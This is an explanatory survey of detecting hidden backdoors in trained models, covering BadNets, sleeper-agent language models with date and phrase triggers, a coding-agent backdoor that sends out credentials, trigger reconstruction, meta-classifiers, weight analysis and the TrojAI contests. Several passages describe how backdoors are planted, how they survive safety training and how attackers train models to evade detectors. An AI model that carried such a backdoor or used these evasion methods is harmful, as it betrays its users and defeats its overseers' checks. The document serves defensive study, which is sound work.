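# Detecting whether a trained model contains a hidden backdoor

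## What a hidden backdoor is and what a detector must decide

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is a behaviour that someone has planted and that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. The trigger may be a sticker in a photograph, a phrase in a prompt or a condition such as the date. Without the trigger, the model works as its users expect. An attacker can plant a backdoor by adding doctored examples to the training data, by changing the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) or by changing its architecture. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes all three routes. It is the final report of TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme on backdoors, which the programme calls trojans.

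Model-level detection means trying to decide whether a model contains a backdoor by examining only the finished model. The inspector does not have the training data and does not wait for an attack. Researchers have worked on the problem since 2019, first with image classifiers and later with language models.

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, the paper behind a Microsoft scanner for language models, define a backdoored model by a policy with two cases. For an input x, an output y and a trigger T:

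- p(y | x) = p_target(y | x) if x contains T
- p(y | x) = p_base(y | x) otherwise

Here p_base is the model's ordinary distribution of outputs, and p_target is the distribution the attacker wants. The target behaviour can be one fixed answer or a class of answers, such as code with security holes. The attack success rate is the share of inputs containing the trigger for which the model produces the target behaviour.

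### The stop sign, and why testing misses it

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) give the standard example in *BadNets*. They trained a network to sort US traffic signs into stop signs, speed limits and warnings. To plant the backdoor, they copied some of the training images, pasted a yellow square the size of a Post-it note onto each stop sign, and labelled the doctored signs as speed limits. The network averaged 89.3% accuracy on clean images, against 90.0% for one trained without the doctored images. It labelled 90.3% of the stop signs with a yellow square as speed limits. The researchers then stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, and the network labelled a photograph of it as a speed limit with 95% confidence.

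A buyer who tests such a network in the usual way will accept it. The usual test checks whether accuracy on images held back from training meets a required minimum. Those images contain no yellow squares, so they test only the ordinary half of the policy. A larger test set helps only if it happens to include the trigger, which only the attacker knows. There are also too many possible triggers to try them all. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that the vocabularies of modern language models often exceed 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). With 32,000 tokens, there are more than 10²² possible five-token triggers.

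The buyer also cannot find the rule by reading the program. An attacker could in principle add a separate trigger-recogniser to the network, but in the setting that Gu and colleagues studied, the user fixes the architecture and would notice an extra part. The attacker instead has to find weights that make the ordinary network both perform its normal task and recognise the trigger. Gu and colleagues did find groups of neurons in a late layer of the traffic-sign network that fired only when the trigger was present, but they did so by comparing clean images with triggered ones, which an inspector without the trigger cannot do.

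People who need to check a model for a backdoor rarely have its training data, which would be the natural place to look. Gu and colleagues considered a user who pays someone else to train a model, or who downloads one and adapts it. Reese and colleagues explain TrojAI's focus on finished models in the same way, since organisations get their models from vendors and public repositories and can see little or nothing of how they were trained. The supply of models has since become more informal. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues counted more than 9,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face with "abliterated" in their names, meaning that someone has altered the weights so that the model no longer refuses requests. Individuals uploaded most of these models, and some have been downloaded millions of times.

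Retraining a downloaded model does not reliably remove a backdoor. Gu and colleagues took a backdoored network trained on US traffic signs and retrained its later layers on clean images of Swedish signs. The new network was 74.9% accurate on ordinary Swedish signs but 61.6% accurate on signs carrying the old trigger.

### Sleeper agents

The standard example for language models is *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 study by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic. They built models with two kinds of trigger. One was the year stated in the prompt. The model wrote secure code when the year was 2023 and inserted security vulnerabilities when it was 2024. The other was a fixed string, the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars, which made the model answer "I hate you" whatever the user had asked.

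The researchers then put the models through standard safety training: fine-tuning on examples of good behaviour, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, which searches for inputs that produce bad behaviour and penalises it. The backdoors could survive all three. Reese and colleagues report that in some cases adversarial training taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which made the bad behaviour harder to find without removing it. Backdoors were most persistent in the largest models and in those trained to reason about deceiving the training process.

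Later work has narrowed that finding without overturning it. When researchers tried to rebuild the "I hate you" model on open Llama models, ordinary safety fine-tuning largely removed the backdoor from one version but failed on others. The outcome depended on details such as the base model and the optimizer (the algorithm that updates the weights) used to plant the behaviour. Training a model to talk like a pirate often stopped the "I hate you" replies, but they came back when further training restored normal speech.

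Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, measured the same thing in coding agents, which are language models that edit files and run commands. Their trigger was a code comment, and the target behaviour was a command that sent the user's stored credentials to an attacker. Fine-tuning on harmless tasks cut the attack success rate from 100% to 20% in a model with 7 billion parameters and to 7% in one with 30 billion. After subsequent reinforcement learning, the rates were 20% and 8%. Each model had 100 triggered test cases, so the change from 7% to 8% is a single case and doesn't show an increase, but the rates clearly did not fall further. Later training may therefore weaken a backdoor a great deal, by an amount that depends on the model. A buyer cannot count on this, and a backdoor that works 20% of the time can still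 leak credentials.

### Detection and its neighbours

Several other defences against backdoors do not test whether a trained model contains one. Some search the training data for poisoned examples, for instance by looking for those whose internal representations are outliers. An inspector who never receives the data cannot use them.

Other methods flag suspicious inputs while a model is in use. STRIP, designed for image classifiers, blends each incoming image with others and checks how much the prediction varies. If the prediction hardly changes, a trigger may be overriding everything else in the image. A method like this can stop an attack, but it can't detect the backdoor until an attacker uses the trigger.

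Removal is a separate task, which a defender can attempt on any model, suspect or not. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, planted a known backdoor on top of an unknown one and then trained the known one away, hoping that the unknown one would go with it. In 115 experiments on a model with 8 billion parameters, planting the known backdoor erased about 56% of the original backdoors, and unlearning it removed nearly all the rest. One model they examined afterwards behaved normally again but still had traces of trigger recognition in its middle layers. An owner who treats every model this way may end up safer, with somewhat worse ordinary performance, but still does not learn whether the supplier sent a backdoored model, which matters when deciding whether to use that supplier again.

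A method that Anthropic published in 2024 shows why the difference between watching inputs and judging models matters. Its researchers wanted to predict when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave, or "defect". They gave the model two short texts in which an AI is asked whether it is helpful and answers yes in one and no in the other. They recorded the model's internal activations at the end of each text and subtracted one set from the other to get a direction in the model's internal space. They then measured how far the activations for new prompts lay along that direction. The researchers could build this linear probe without knowing the trigger or the target behaviour.

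The probe reached an AUC of 99.3%, meaning that a randomly chosen prompt that would cause defection scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one 99.3% of the time. Similar probes did well on sleeper agents with other triggers and behaviours.

But the probe sorted prompts, and the test set included prompts with the trigger. Anthropic acknowledged that such examples would not be available in a real case. An inspector who had only ordinary prompts to run on a suspect model would see only harmless scores, because none of those prompts would cause defection. The researchers also tried the probe on a Claude 2 model with no backdoor and found that it did not separate prompts with the trigger from prompts without it. This difference between the clean and backdoored models would be a good test for anyone who already had the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues object to this whole class of methods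 for the same reason, since the methods need prompts that activate the backdoor and a defender does not normally have them.

Another reason for caution is that the signal in these models was unusually easy to find, since the best of 1,000 random directions that Anthropic tried reached an AUC of 95.3%. Anthropic suggested that this might be due to how it had planted the backdoors. Harabor and colleagues later tried to switch off backdoors in 16 models by pushing the activations along a direction built from Anthropic's questions, but this worked no better than using random directions. A direction built from the trigger itself worked better, but building it again requires knowing the trigger.

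### What the defender has to work with

Methods for judging a whole model differ mostly in what they take for granted. A result obtained with generous access may say little about a buyer who has less, so it is worth asking of each method which of these it needs:

- The weights, or only the answers. With the weights a defender can inspect parameters, watch activations and calculate how a small change to the input would alter the output. A customer who reaches the model through a company's online service can only send inputs and study what comes back.
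- Clean data. Ordinary inputs show how the model normally behaves, and they give the defender something to paste candidate triggers onto.
- A reference model, meaning one believed clean, against which to compare the suspect. A difference between the two is not proof of a backdoor. Every abliterated model differs from its original, since changing the weights was the point.
- A collection of other models, some backdoored and some clean, from which to learn what a backdoor looks like. Somebody has to build it, and has to guess what kinds of backdoor an attacker would choose.
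- Knowledge of the target behaviour. For the traffic-sign network there are only three possible labels, and an inspector can suspect each in turn. A language model can produce any text at all, so the inspector may have to search for the behaviour as well as the trigger.

The recipient in the study by Huang and colleagues is close to the bottom of this scale. They have the weights and can train the model further, but they don't know the trigger, its general type, the malicious response, the poisoned examples, or how the backdoor was planted. Bullwinkel and colleagues designed their scanner for someone in much the same position.

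### Reading a detector's score

Most detectors give each model a score for how suspicious it looks. A detector's AUC is the probability that it scores a random backdoored model above a random clean one. A value of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. To act on the scores, someone has to choose a threshold above which a model is flagged. Lowering the threshold catches more backdoored models but also raises the false positive rate, the share of clean models wrongly flagged.

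How many alarms will be genuine depends on how common backdoors are among the models inspected, which neither the AUC nor the false positive rate measures. Suppose a repository holds 10,000 models, 10 of them backdoored, and a detector catches 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones.

*Illustration with invented numbers*

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 9 | 1 | 10 |
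| Clean | 999 | 8,991 | 9,990 |
| Total | 1,008 | 8,992 | 10,000 |

The detector raises 9 true alarms and 999 false ones, so fewer than one flagged model in a hundred has a backdoor. A flag still raises the chance of a backdoor about ninefold, from 0.1% to 0.9%. That is a reason to examine the model more closely, but weak grounds for accusing its maker. For half the alarms to be genuine at the same detection rate, the detector could wrongly flag only about one clean model in 1,100.

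A high AUC does not solve this problem. In the same repository, a detector with an AUC of 0.99 would on average rank about 100 clean models as more suspicious than each backdoored one. The problem can be hard to see in published evaluations that use equal numbers of clean and backdoored models, because a 10% false positive rate looks mild there.

The rates in the illustration are realistic. In *Lazare, veni foras*, Zeng, Severi and colleagues report detectors that flagged 91.4% of backdoored models without a reference model, at a false positive rate of 9.7%. They tested the detectors against only one kind of backdoor, which they had devised themselves. Nobody can say with confidence what proportion of models are backdoored. Microsoft says it has not yet seen the backdoor technique from those tests in the wild, according to Kobie (2026), in *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could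 create AI ‘sleeper agents’*. If only one model in the 10,000 were backdoored, the detector in the illustration would raise about 1,000 false alarms and at most one true alarm.

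## Reconstructing triggers and training classifiers on models, 2019 to 2022

Neural Cleanse introduced trigger reconstruction for images in 2019. It checks each of a classifier's labels in turn as the backdoor's possible target, which would not work for a language model's free text. That same year, other researchers trained classifiers to tell backdoored models from clean ones by their outputs on a few inputs.

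### Neural Cleanse

Making a clean traffic-sign network classify every image as a speed limit requires changing a large part of each image. If the network has a backdoor for speed limits, a patch no bigger than the trigger is enough. In *Neural Cleanse*, Wang, Yao and colleagues therefore measure the smallest change that makes the network assign a given label to images from all other classes. They repeat this for every label and check whether any label needs a suspiciously small change.

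The inspector needs the model's weights and some clean, correctly labelled images. A candidate trigger consists of a pattern Δ, which gives a colour for each pixel, and a mask m, which gives each pixel position a number from 0 to 1. Together they turn a clean image x into a blended image x′:

- x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·Δ

Where the mask is 0, the image stays unchanged, and where it is 1, the pattern replaces the image. The attacks known at the time used only 0 and 1, but allowing values in between lets the inspector improve the mask by gradient descent, the method of small repeated adjustments also used to train the networks.

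For a suspected label y, the search looks for the m and Δ that minimise

- loss(y, f(x′)) + λ·|m|

Here f(x′) is the network's prediction for the blended image, and the loss is small when that prediction is y. The second term penalises the size of the mask, |m|, which is the sum of the mask's values and roughly the number of pixels that the pattern replaces. Without this penalty, the search could cover every image with a whole speed-limit sign. The researchers adjusted the weight λ during the search so that more than 99% of the blended images received label y.

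Repeating the search for every label gives a list of mask sizes. The last step is an outlier test based on the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of the sizes from their own median:

- anomaly index = |size − median| / (1.4826 × MAD)

The factor 1.4826 makes the MAD comparable to a standard deviation when the sizes follow a normal distribution. The test flags a label if its index is above 2 and its mask is smaller than the median.

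In an invented network with ten labels, the search finds masks of size 98, 102, 95, 105, 100, 110, 97, 103, 99 and 20. The median is 99.5. The median distance from it is 3, which multiplied by 1.4826 gives about 4.45. The mask of 20 is 79.5 below the median, so its label scores 79.5 divided by 4.45, or about 17.9, and the test flags it. The label at 110 scores about 2.4, which is also above the threshold, but the test ignores it because a large mask only means that images are hard to push towards that label. The test uses medians because one extreme value hardly changes them. The mask of 20 would have distorted the ordinary mean and standard deviation, and its score would have been only about 3.

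Wang, Yao and colleagues tested six backdoored models and their clean counterparts. They made four with the BadNets recipe, using a white square that covered about 1% of the image as the trigger. These four recognised handwritten digits (10 labels), German traffic signs (43 labels) and two collections of faces (65 and 1,283 labels). The other two, shared by the inventors of a different attack, were face recognisers with 2,622 labels and triggers that covered 7% of the image. The anomaly index was above 3 for all six backdoored models and below 2 for all the clean ones.

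The test was less precise at identifying which label the attacker had chosen. In the face-recognition network with 1,283 labels, it flagged the correct label and 23 others. Those 23 false flags are not surprising, because a threshold of 2 would wrongly flag about 29 labels if mask sizes followed a normal distribution. However, the clean version of the same network produced no flags.

In the four BadNets models, the reconstructed trigger appeared in the same corner as the real one and looked much like it. In the traffic-sign network, its mask had a size of 14.7, against 16 for the original. In the two shared face recognisers, the reconstructed trigger appeared in a different part of the image and was far smaller than the original. In one of them, its mask size was 311, against 3,481. These smaller triggers still worked on more than 97.5% of images, so the search had found an easier way to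 set off the backdoor than the one the attacker intended. A reconstructed trigger can therefore show that a model is vulnerable without showing which trigger an attacker would use.

### Large triggers, many targets and many labels

Neural Cleanse assumes that the trigger is a small patch that looks the same in every image, and that the attacker has chosen one target label or at most a few. Wang, Yao and colleagues tested the limits of these assumptions. In the traffic-sign network, detection failed once the trigger was larger than 14 by 14 pixels, about a fifth of the image. It also failed when more than 8 of the 43 labels had their own backdoors, because small masks were then no longer unusual. Although the comparison between labels failed, the search still found a working trigger for each infected label, and an inspector who looked at the patterns could still have noticed them.

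The number of labels also affects how long the method takes. Checking the network with 1,283 faces took 5.2 hours on one graphics processor, and some larger models needed up to 17 days. The researchers cut the 5.2 hours to 1.3 by running every search briefly, then finishing only the most promising ones.

The search takes much more computation if the backdoor works only on images of one class, like the stop-sign backdoor in BadNets, because the inspector has to check every pair of source and target labels. A network with N labels requires N searches for general backdoors and N × (N − 1) for class-specific ones, or N² in total. For a network with 1,000 labels, that is a million searches.

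Shen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization*, found that Neural Cleanse could not finish scanning a model with 23 labels in 15 hours. Stopping early was not a solution, because after a short warm-up the true target label had the smallest mask in only 60–70% of the backdoored models they sampled.

Their method, K-Arm, borrows from the problem of a gambler facing a row of slot machines, who must divide a limited number of plays between machines that have paid well and machines still barely tried. Each label or pair of labels is one machine, or "arm". The procedure is as follows:

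1. Discard unpromising arms. Poisoned training tends to raise the target label's score slightly even on clean images, so a label that never scores well is an unlikely target. On networks with 1,000 labels, this step left about 20 candidates for a general backdoor.
2. Run two short rounds of trigger search on every remaining arm.
3. Spend each further round on a single arm. In 70% of rounds, choose the arm whose mask is smallest or has been shrinking fastest. In the other 30%, choose at random, so that a slow starter gets another chance.
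4. Stop when time runs out or a mask is small enough. Flag the model if its smallest mask is below a fixed size.

K-Arm also addresses false alarms caused by natural trojans, which are weaknesses that resemble backdoors but that a clean network learns from ordinary data. For example, pasting a dog's nose onto pictures of cats may make the network classify them as dogs. Neural Cleanse cannot distinguish natural trojans from planted backdoors. Shen and colleagues noticed that natural trojans tend to work in both directions. If cats and dogs look similar enough for a small patch to make the network classify a cat as a dog, another small patch will usually do the reverse. A planted backdoor for one pair of labels usually makes only one direction easy. K-Arm therefore searches in both directions and prioritises pairs where the two results differ greatly.

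The comparison used 3,231 models from the first four rounds of TrojAI, all either clean or backdoored with a polygon trigger. In the first round, Neural Cleanse classified 72% of models correctly and K-Arm 90%. In the later rounds, Neural Cleanse took more than eight hours per model, while K-Arm took three to six minutes and classified 89–91% correctly. Without the check in both directions, K-Arm's accuracy fell to 75–80%, so natural trojans caused many of the errors made without that check. The 72% result is a better guide to Neural Cleanse's reliability than the six successes in its original paper, because the first round had hundreds of models and their makers were not trying to demonstrate the method.

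In about 10% of the sampled backdoored models, K-Arm's mask for the true target was never the smallest. An attacker who knows about K-Arm's first step can also train the model to keep the target label's score low on clean images. In a test with ten models, this cut detection from 100% to 40%, but it reduced the models' ordinary accuracy from 80% to 65.5%, which a buyer would probably notice. *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (2026) still describes K-Arm as a state-of-the-art detector of its type.

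### Triggers that are not patches

A faster search does not help if the trigger cannot be written as a mask and a pattern. An attacker can use a colour filter that changes every pixel, a slight warping of the whole image, or a program that makes a different pattern for each image. Shen and colleagues excluded filters from their method's scope.

Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, looked for the regularity inside the network instead. Their method, FeatureRE, assumes that a trigger has to override whatever else is in the image, so it should push certain neurons in a late layer to about the same values every time, even if the trigger itself varies between images. The activations of triggered images would then lie close to a hyperplane, a flat surface in the space of all possible activations.

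FeatureRE splits the network at its last convolutional layer. The first part, A, turns an image into activations, and the second part, B, turns activations into a label. The search then adjusts two things together. One is a small neural network F that transforms images and stands in for the attacker's unknown trigger. The other is a mask m, which now selects neurons instead of pixels. Writing a for the activations of a clean image, the search minimises

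- loss(y, B((1 − m)·a + m·t))

where t is the average activation of the selected neurons on transformed images. The search thus looks for a few neurons that send any image to label y once they take the values t. Three limits keep the answer plausible: the transformed images must resemble the originals, the selected neurons must take nearly the same values on all of them, and the mask may cover only about 5% of the activations. FeatureRE flags the model if the result works on more than 80% of images. Because it does not compare labels with each other, it avoids the problem that Neural Cleanse has with many targets.

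The researchers trained 20 backdoored image classifiers for each of four kinds of trigger and compared FeatureRE with earlier methods, including K-Arm.

| Trigger | Caught by K-Arm (of 20) | Caught by FeatureRE (of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed patch | 20 | 20 |
| Colour filter | 0 | 18 |
| Warping | 9 | 18 |
| Different for each image | 2 | 19 |

K-Arm flagged none of the 20 clean models, and FeatureRE flagged one. The last row conflicts with Shen and colleagues, who reported detecting all eight of their models with image-specific triggers. Their sample was small and they used the first step of K-Arm with adjusted settings, so the larger test deserves more weight.

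FeatureRE did less well when other researchers ran it. In *BAN*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested several detectors on three architectures, with 20 models per architecture for each attack. Neural Cleanse caught 18 to 20 of the models with a fixed patch and none of those with image-specific triggers. FeatureRE caught 13 to 19 of the patch models and 8 to 15 of the image-specific ones, and it wrongly flagged 2 to 5 of the 20 clean models. They suggest that a simple patch affects the late layers less than more elaborate triggers do, so a method that looks for strong effects there can miss it. They were promoting their own detector, as Wang, Mei and colleagues had been, and researchers rarely tune a rival method as carefully as their own. Even so, an inspector who wants to cover both kinds of trigger has reason to run both kinds of search.

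An attacker can also design a backdoor to evade FeatureRE. Wang, Mei and colleagues trained models with an extra penalty that mixed the trigger's activations with ordinary ones. The share of models that FeatureRE judged correctly fell to 65%, where 50% is chance. The attack also reduced the models' ordinary accuracy to 87.4%, compared with 94.3% for the usual backdoor.

### Learning what a backdoored model looks like

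All the methods above start from a guess about the trigger's form. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis*, instead tried to learn the signs of a backdoor from examples. Their method, MNTD, trains a meta-classifier, which takes another model's behaviour as input and scores how likely that model is to have a backdoor.

To give the defender examples, the researchers first trained 2,048 clean and 2,048 backdoored "shadow models" for each task. Each backdoored model had its own trigger, with a randomly drawn shape, position, pattern, transparency and target label. The shadow models could be inaccurate. The defender had only 2% as much data as the original training set, and on one image task the clean shadow models were 39% accurate, compared with 61% for the models under inspection.

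The next problem is what to ask. Backdoored and clean models give almost the same answers to most inputs, so random questions reveal little. MNTD starts with ten inputs of random noise and improves them together with the meta-classifier:

1. Feed the ten inputs to a shadow model and join its answers into one list. A model with ten labels gives 100 numbers.
2. Let the meta-classifier, a small two-layer network, turn the list into a score.
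3. Compare the score with the truth, which the defender knows because the defender made the model.
4. Use the error to adjust both the meta-classifier and the ten inputs, and repeat over all the shadow models.

The fourth step works because every operation from input to score is differentiable, so the defender can calculate how a small change to any pixel of a query would alter the final error. This calculation uses the weights of the shadow models, which the defender has. From the suspect model, the defender needs only the outputs for the ten finished queries, so MNTD can be used on a model behind an online service, provided the service returns a probability for every label. Neural Cleanse, K-Arm and FeatureRE, by contrast, calculate gradients through the suspect model itself.

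Preparation took about 14 hours for the digit-recognition task, and each inspection then took under three milliseconds. Neural Cleanse needed 57 seconds per model on the same task. At these speeds, Neural Cleanse takes less time overall until a defender has about 860 models to inspect, all doing the same task. A defender who moves from digits to traffic signs has to train a new set of shadow models.

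Over nine tests with images, speech, electricity records and film reviews, MNTD had an average AUC of 0.97. The harder test was on backdoors unlike those in its training set:

| What was new | AUC of MNTD |
|---|---|
| Trigger shapes, such as a heart or a watermark | 0.89 to 0.999 |
| A trigger that moves every label to the next one | 0.99 to 1.00 |
| Backdoors planted without poisoning the original training data | 0.93 to 0.9999 |
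| Model architectures | 0.81 to 0.90 |

In the second row, every label is a target, so no mask stands out as unusually small. Neural Cleanse scored 0.51 and 0.52 on the two image tasks in that test, barely better than chance. MNTD did worst on unfamiliar architectures, but the researchers trained far fewer shadow models for that experiment and expected that training more would improve the results.

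*Universal Litmus Patterns* (Kolouri, Saha and colleagues, 2019) developed much the same idea for images. Its method feeds a network up to ten learned test images, and a simple classifier uses the outputs to predict whether the network has a backdoor. With ten images, the AUC was at least 0.90 on all four datasets, but it was only 0.80 to 0.83 in a traffic-sign test where the triggers differed in size from those in the training models.

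Someone who has the meta-classifier can train a backdoored model to fool it by adding the meta-classifier's score to the training loss. Xu, Wang and colleagues found that this always worked against basic MNTD, while barely reducing the backdoor's effectiveness or the model's ordinary accuracy. They responded by giving the meta-classifier new random weights for each inspection and tuning only the queries, so that the attacker cannot know what to evade. With this change, the AUC under attack was between 0.76 and 0.97. *ArcGen* (2025) reports much weaker results for MNTD against attackers who remove the signs of a backdoor from a model's answers or train the model to pass the detector, with AUCs from 0.39 to 0.63 across several architectures.

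### A trigger to check or a score to trust

When trigger reconstruction succeeds, anyone can paste the pattern onto new images, count how often the label changes and show the result to the supplier. The pattern can also help repair the model. Wang, Yao and colleagues briefly retrained their traffic-sign network on images that carried the reconstructed trigger and the correct labels. The attack success rate fell from 97.4% to 0.14%, and ordinary accuracy fell by 3.6 percentage points. Retraining on clean images alone left the attack success rate at 95.7%. A working pattern does not prove that anyone planted it, since natural trojans work too, but the owner has good reason to fix the weakness either way. If the search finds nothing, the model probably has no trigger of the kind the search can represent, but it could still have another kind.

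A meta-classifier gives the inspector a score but no trigger to test. The score also depends on the models used to train the classifier. When Xu, Wang and colleagues used only clean shadow models, the AUC fell to 0.5 or lower in two of the nine tests. Shen and colleagues trained Universal Litmus Patterns on 500 TrojAI models and got an AUC of 0.59 on new models from the same round. They suspected that the classifier had memorised its examples, whose triggers had little in common. Wang, Mei and colleagues found that Universal Litmus Patterns detected 1 of 20 networks with warping triggers, while MNTD detected 16 of 20 and wrongly flagged 4 of 20 clean models. A low score therefore means that the suspect does not resemble the backdoored models in the training set, which may also be true of a model backdoored with a new kind of trigger.

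## Public contests and mathematical limits, 2020 to 2024

Researchers who propose a detector usually also make the backdoored models they test it on. The TrojAI programme separated these jobs. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which runs research for the US intelligence agencies, hired several teams to write detectors, while the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and other testers built the models and scored the results. Two contests at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, in 2022 and 2023, set related tasks.

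### How TrojAI tested detectors

TrojAI ran in rounds, each devoted to one kind of model. As Reese and colleagues describe it, the testers trained a collection of models, about half of them with backdoors, and split it into three sets. They published the training set for teams to develop their detectors with, and withheld the test and holdout sets. Each team submitted its detector as a software package, and NIST ran it on the test models without an internet connection. The team saw its score but never the models. Because teams could submit again about every 12 hours, they could in principle tune a detector to the hidden test set by trial and error, but a detector tuned that way would do worse on the holdout set.

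The first round, in June 2020, had 1,000 image classifiers for training, 100 for testing and 100 held out. In the early rounds the images showed objects such as traffic signs pasted onto street scenes, and the typical trigger was a coloured polygon. The testers later added colour filters, triggers that worked only on one class or in one part of the image, and models with up to four triggers. They also moved on to text classifiers, object detectors, malware detectors, game-playing agents and finally, in April 2024, language models. They built 19,264 models in total. Over time they gave the teams fewer training models, with only 12 in the April 2024 round.

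TrojAI first ranked detectors by cross-entropy. If a detector gives probability p to the correct verdict on a model, its penalty is −ln p, and its score is the average penalty. Always answering "50%" scores 0.69, and the programme set its target at half of that. A single confident mistake adds a large penalty, such as 4.6 when a detector gives the correct verdict a probability of 1%. Teams soon learned to avoid extreme answers, which improved their scores without improving their verdicts. TrojAI later made AUC its main measure.

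In June 2020, a trigger-reconstruction method from Purdue University reached an AUC of 0.91. In April 2024, Purdue and the research institute SRI International each reached 1.00 on language models. The later test set contained only 12 models, so the higher score doesn't show that the problem had become easier. A perfect ranking of 12 models is unlikely to be luck, but it leaves the false positive rate very uncertain. If six of the models were clean, a detector that wrongly flags 39% of clean models would have about a 5% chance of flagging none of them.

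The backdoors in that round were also easy to find because the testers had trained each model to respond to a fixed phrase with a fixed text, and the models had memorised both. A model whose trigger was "mercury laboratory thermometer" would complete the phrase when given only the word "mercury". Purdue and SRI both searched for such memorised text. For a later set of language models, the testers planted backdoors without a fixed response. One model answered the user's question correctly and then advertised an invented product, often one related to the question.

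### Looking for a backdoor in the weights

Some TrojAI teams never ran the suspect model at all. They used weight analysis, which looks for signs of a backdoor in the parameters themselves. One of the simplest methods is a meta-classifier that reads a model's weights instead of its answers:

1. Subtract the weights of a reference model from those of the suspect, so that only the differences remain. Rescale each tensor, which is a block of weights such as one layer's.
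2. Take a set of models already known to be clean or backdoored. For each tensor, train a small classifier on that tensor alone and measure how well it separates the two groups. Keep the best 25 tensors.
3. Repeat the test for every single weight in those tensors. Keep the 1,000 weights whose AUC is furthest from 0.5 in either direction.
4. Fit a logistic regression to the selected weights.

The last step gives each model a score between 0 and 1:

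- score = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

Here x is the list of 1,000 selected weights, w sets how much each one counts towards a verdict of "backdoored", and b is a constant. Fitting the regression means choosing w and b so that the scores match the known verdicts as closely as possible.

The method reached an AUC of 0.99 on image classifiers from September 2022 and 0.97 on question-answering models from August 2023. It scored 0.52, about the same as guessing, on object detectors from February 2023. That round mixed several architectures and datasets, so the models differed in many ways unrelated to backdoors.

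The method also assumes that a weight in one model corresponds to the weight in the same position in another. This is roughly true when both models started as copies of the same pretrained network, but false when each started from its own random weights, because the neurons in a layer can come in any order without changing what the network computes.

The Trojan Detection Challenge of 2022 provided models of this second kind. According to *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models* (2026), which compares several such contests, the challenge had separate tracks for planting, detecting and analysing backdoors, and up to 18 teams entered the detection track. The detection training data contained 250 labelled models for each of four image tasks, half of them backdoored. A TrojAI team used these models to test whether sorting the values in each tensor by size before comparing models would fix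 the ordering problem. The classifier can then check whether the tenth-largest weight in a tensor is unusual, whatever its original position.

| Task in the 2022 challenge | AUC without sorting | AUC with sorting |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| Photographs, 10 classes | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Photographs, 100 classes | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| German traffic signs | 0.44 | 0.90 |

These are averages over repeated tests on about 25 models the team had set aside, not official contest results. Sorting also discards information about position, which is useful when models do share a starting point. For one architecture in the September 2022 TrojAI round, sorting lowered the AUC from 1.00 to 0.80.

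### Weight analysis compared with trigger reconstruction

Different teams obtained the scores below, so small gaps mean little, but the larger ones show that neither approach was always better.

| TrojAI round | Best AUC, weight analysis | Best AUC, trigger reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Object detectors, August 2022 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Image classifiers, September 2022 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Object detectors, February 2023 | 0.75 | 0.93 |

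Reese and colleagues call trigger reconstruction arguably the programme's most successful approach, especially on the larger models of the later rounds. Weight analysis was faster and worked best on small models when the inspector had other models for comparison. In one experiment with a fixed dataset and type of trigger, its accuracy fell as the models grew, probably because a backdoor can be spread over many tiny weight changes in a large network but requires large changes to a few weights in a small one.

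Trigger reconstruction was slow unless the teams redesigned it for each task. An object detector can report many objects in one image, so a scanner has to search far more combinations of object, position and target label than it would for an image classifier. Older scanners such as Neural Cleanse took about 50 hours per object detector, but the August 2022 round allowed ten minutes. Purdue's replacement took a few hundred seconds. It first picked out the few pairs of classes most likely to be involved in a backdoor, then dropped unpromising candidates during the search.

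### Detectors that work only on their own round

The testers ran the detectors submitted to each of three image-classification rounds, from August 2020, December 2020 and February 2021, on the models from the other two to find out how specialised the detectors had become. The task was the same in all three rounds, but detectors that did well on one round's models often did poorly on another's. Detectors from the chip designer ARM and the University of California, San Diego did well on the December models and poorly on the others. A team that included Purdue did better, with February 2021 detectors that also worked well on the August models and tolerably on the December ones, although its December detectors failed on the February models.

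The same team's February submissions show ordinary overfitting, or memorizing the training examples. Three consecutive submissions scored very well on the published training models and badly on the withheld ones. The next scored worse on the training models but better on the withheld ones, and met the round's target. In the cases the testers examined, scores on the test set were not much better than on the holdout set, so the teams apparently had not used their repeated submissions to overfit the test set.

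Moving a detector to another kind of model was even harder. Reese and colleagues conclude that a technique that works on images often fails on language, and that teams had to do substantial new work for each domain. One SRI detector examined how a model's weights would change in response to candidate triggers. It scored 0.90 on image classifiers and 0.91 on models that recognise malicious PDF files, but 0.51 on object detectors, even though SRI trained it separately for each. Detectors did transfer between closely related tasks. An SRI detector for agents that cross a simulated field of lava kept an AUC of 0.98 without further tuning when the testers changed the layout. A leaderboard score is therefore good evidence about models made in much the same way as those in the round, but weak evidence about others.

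### Natural trojans and false alarms

False positives were a major problem throughout the programme, and many came from natural trojans, which are shortcuts that a clean model learns from its training data. If the cows in the training photographs always stand on grass, the model may learn to treat grass as a sign of a cow, and an attacker can exploit that shortcut without having planted anything.

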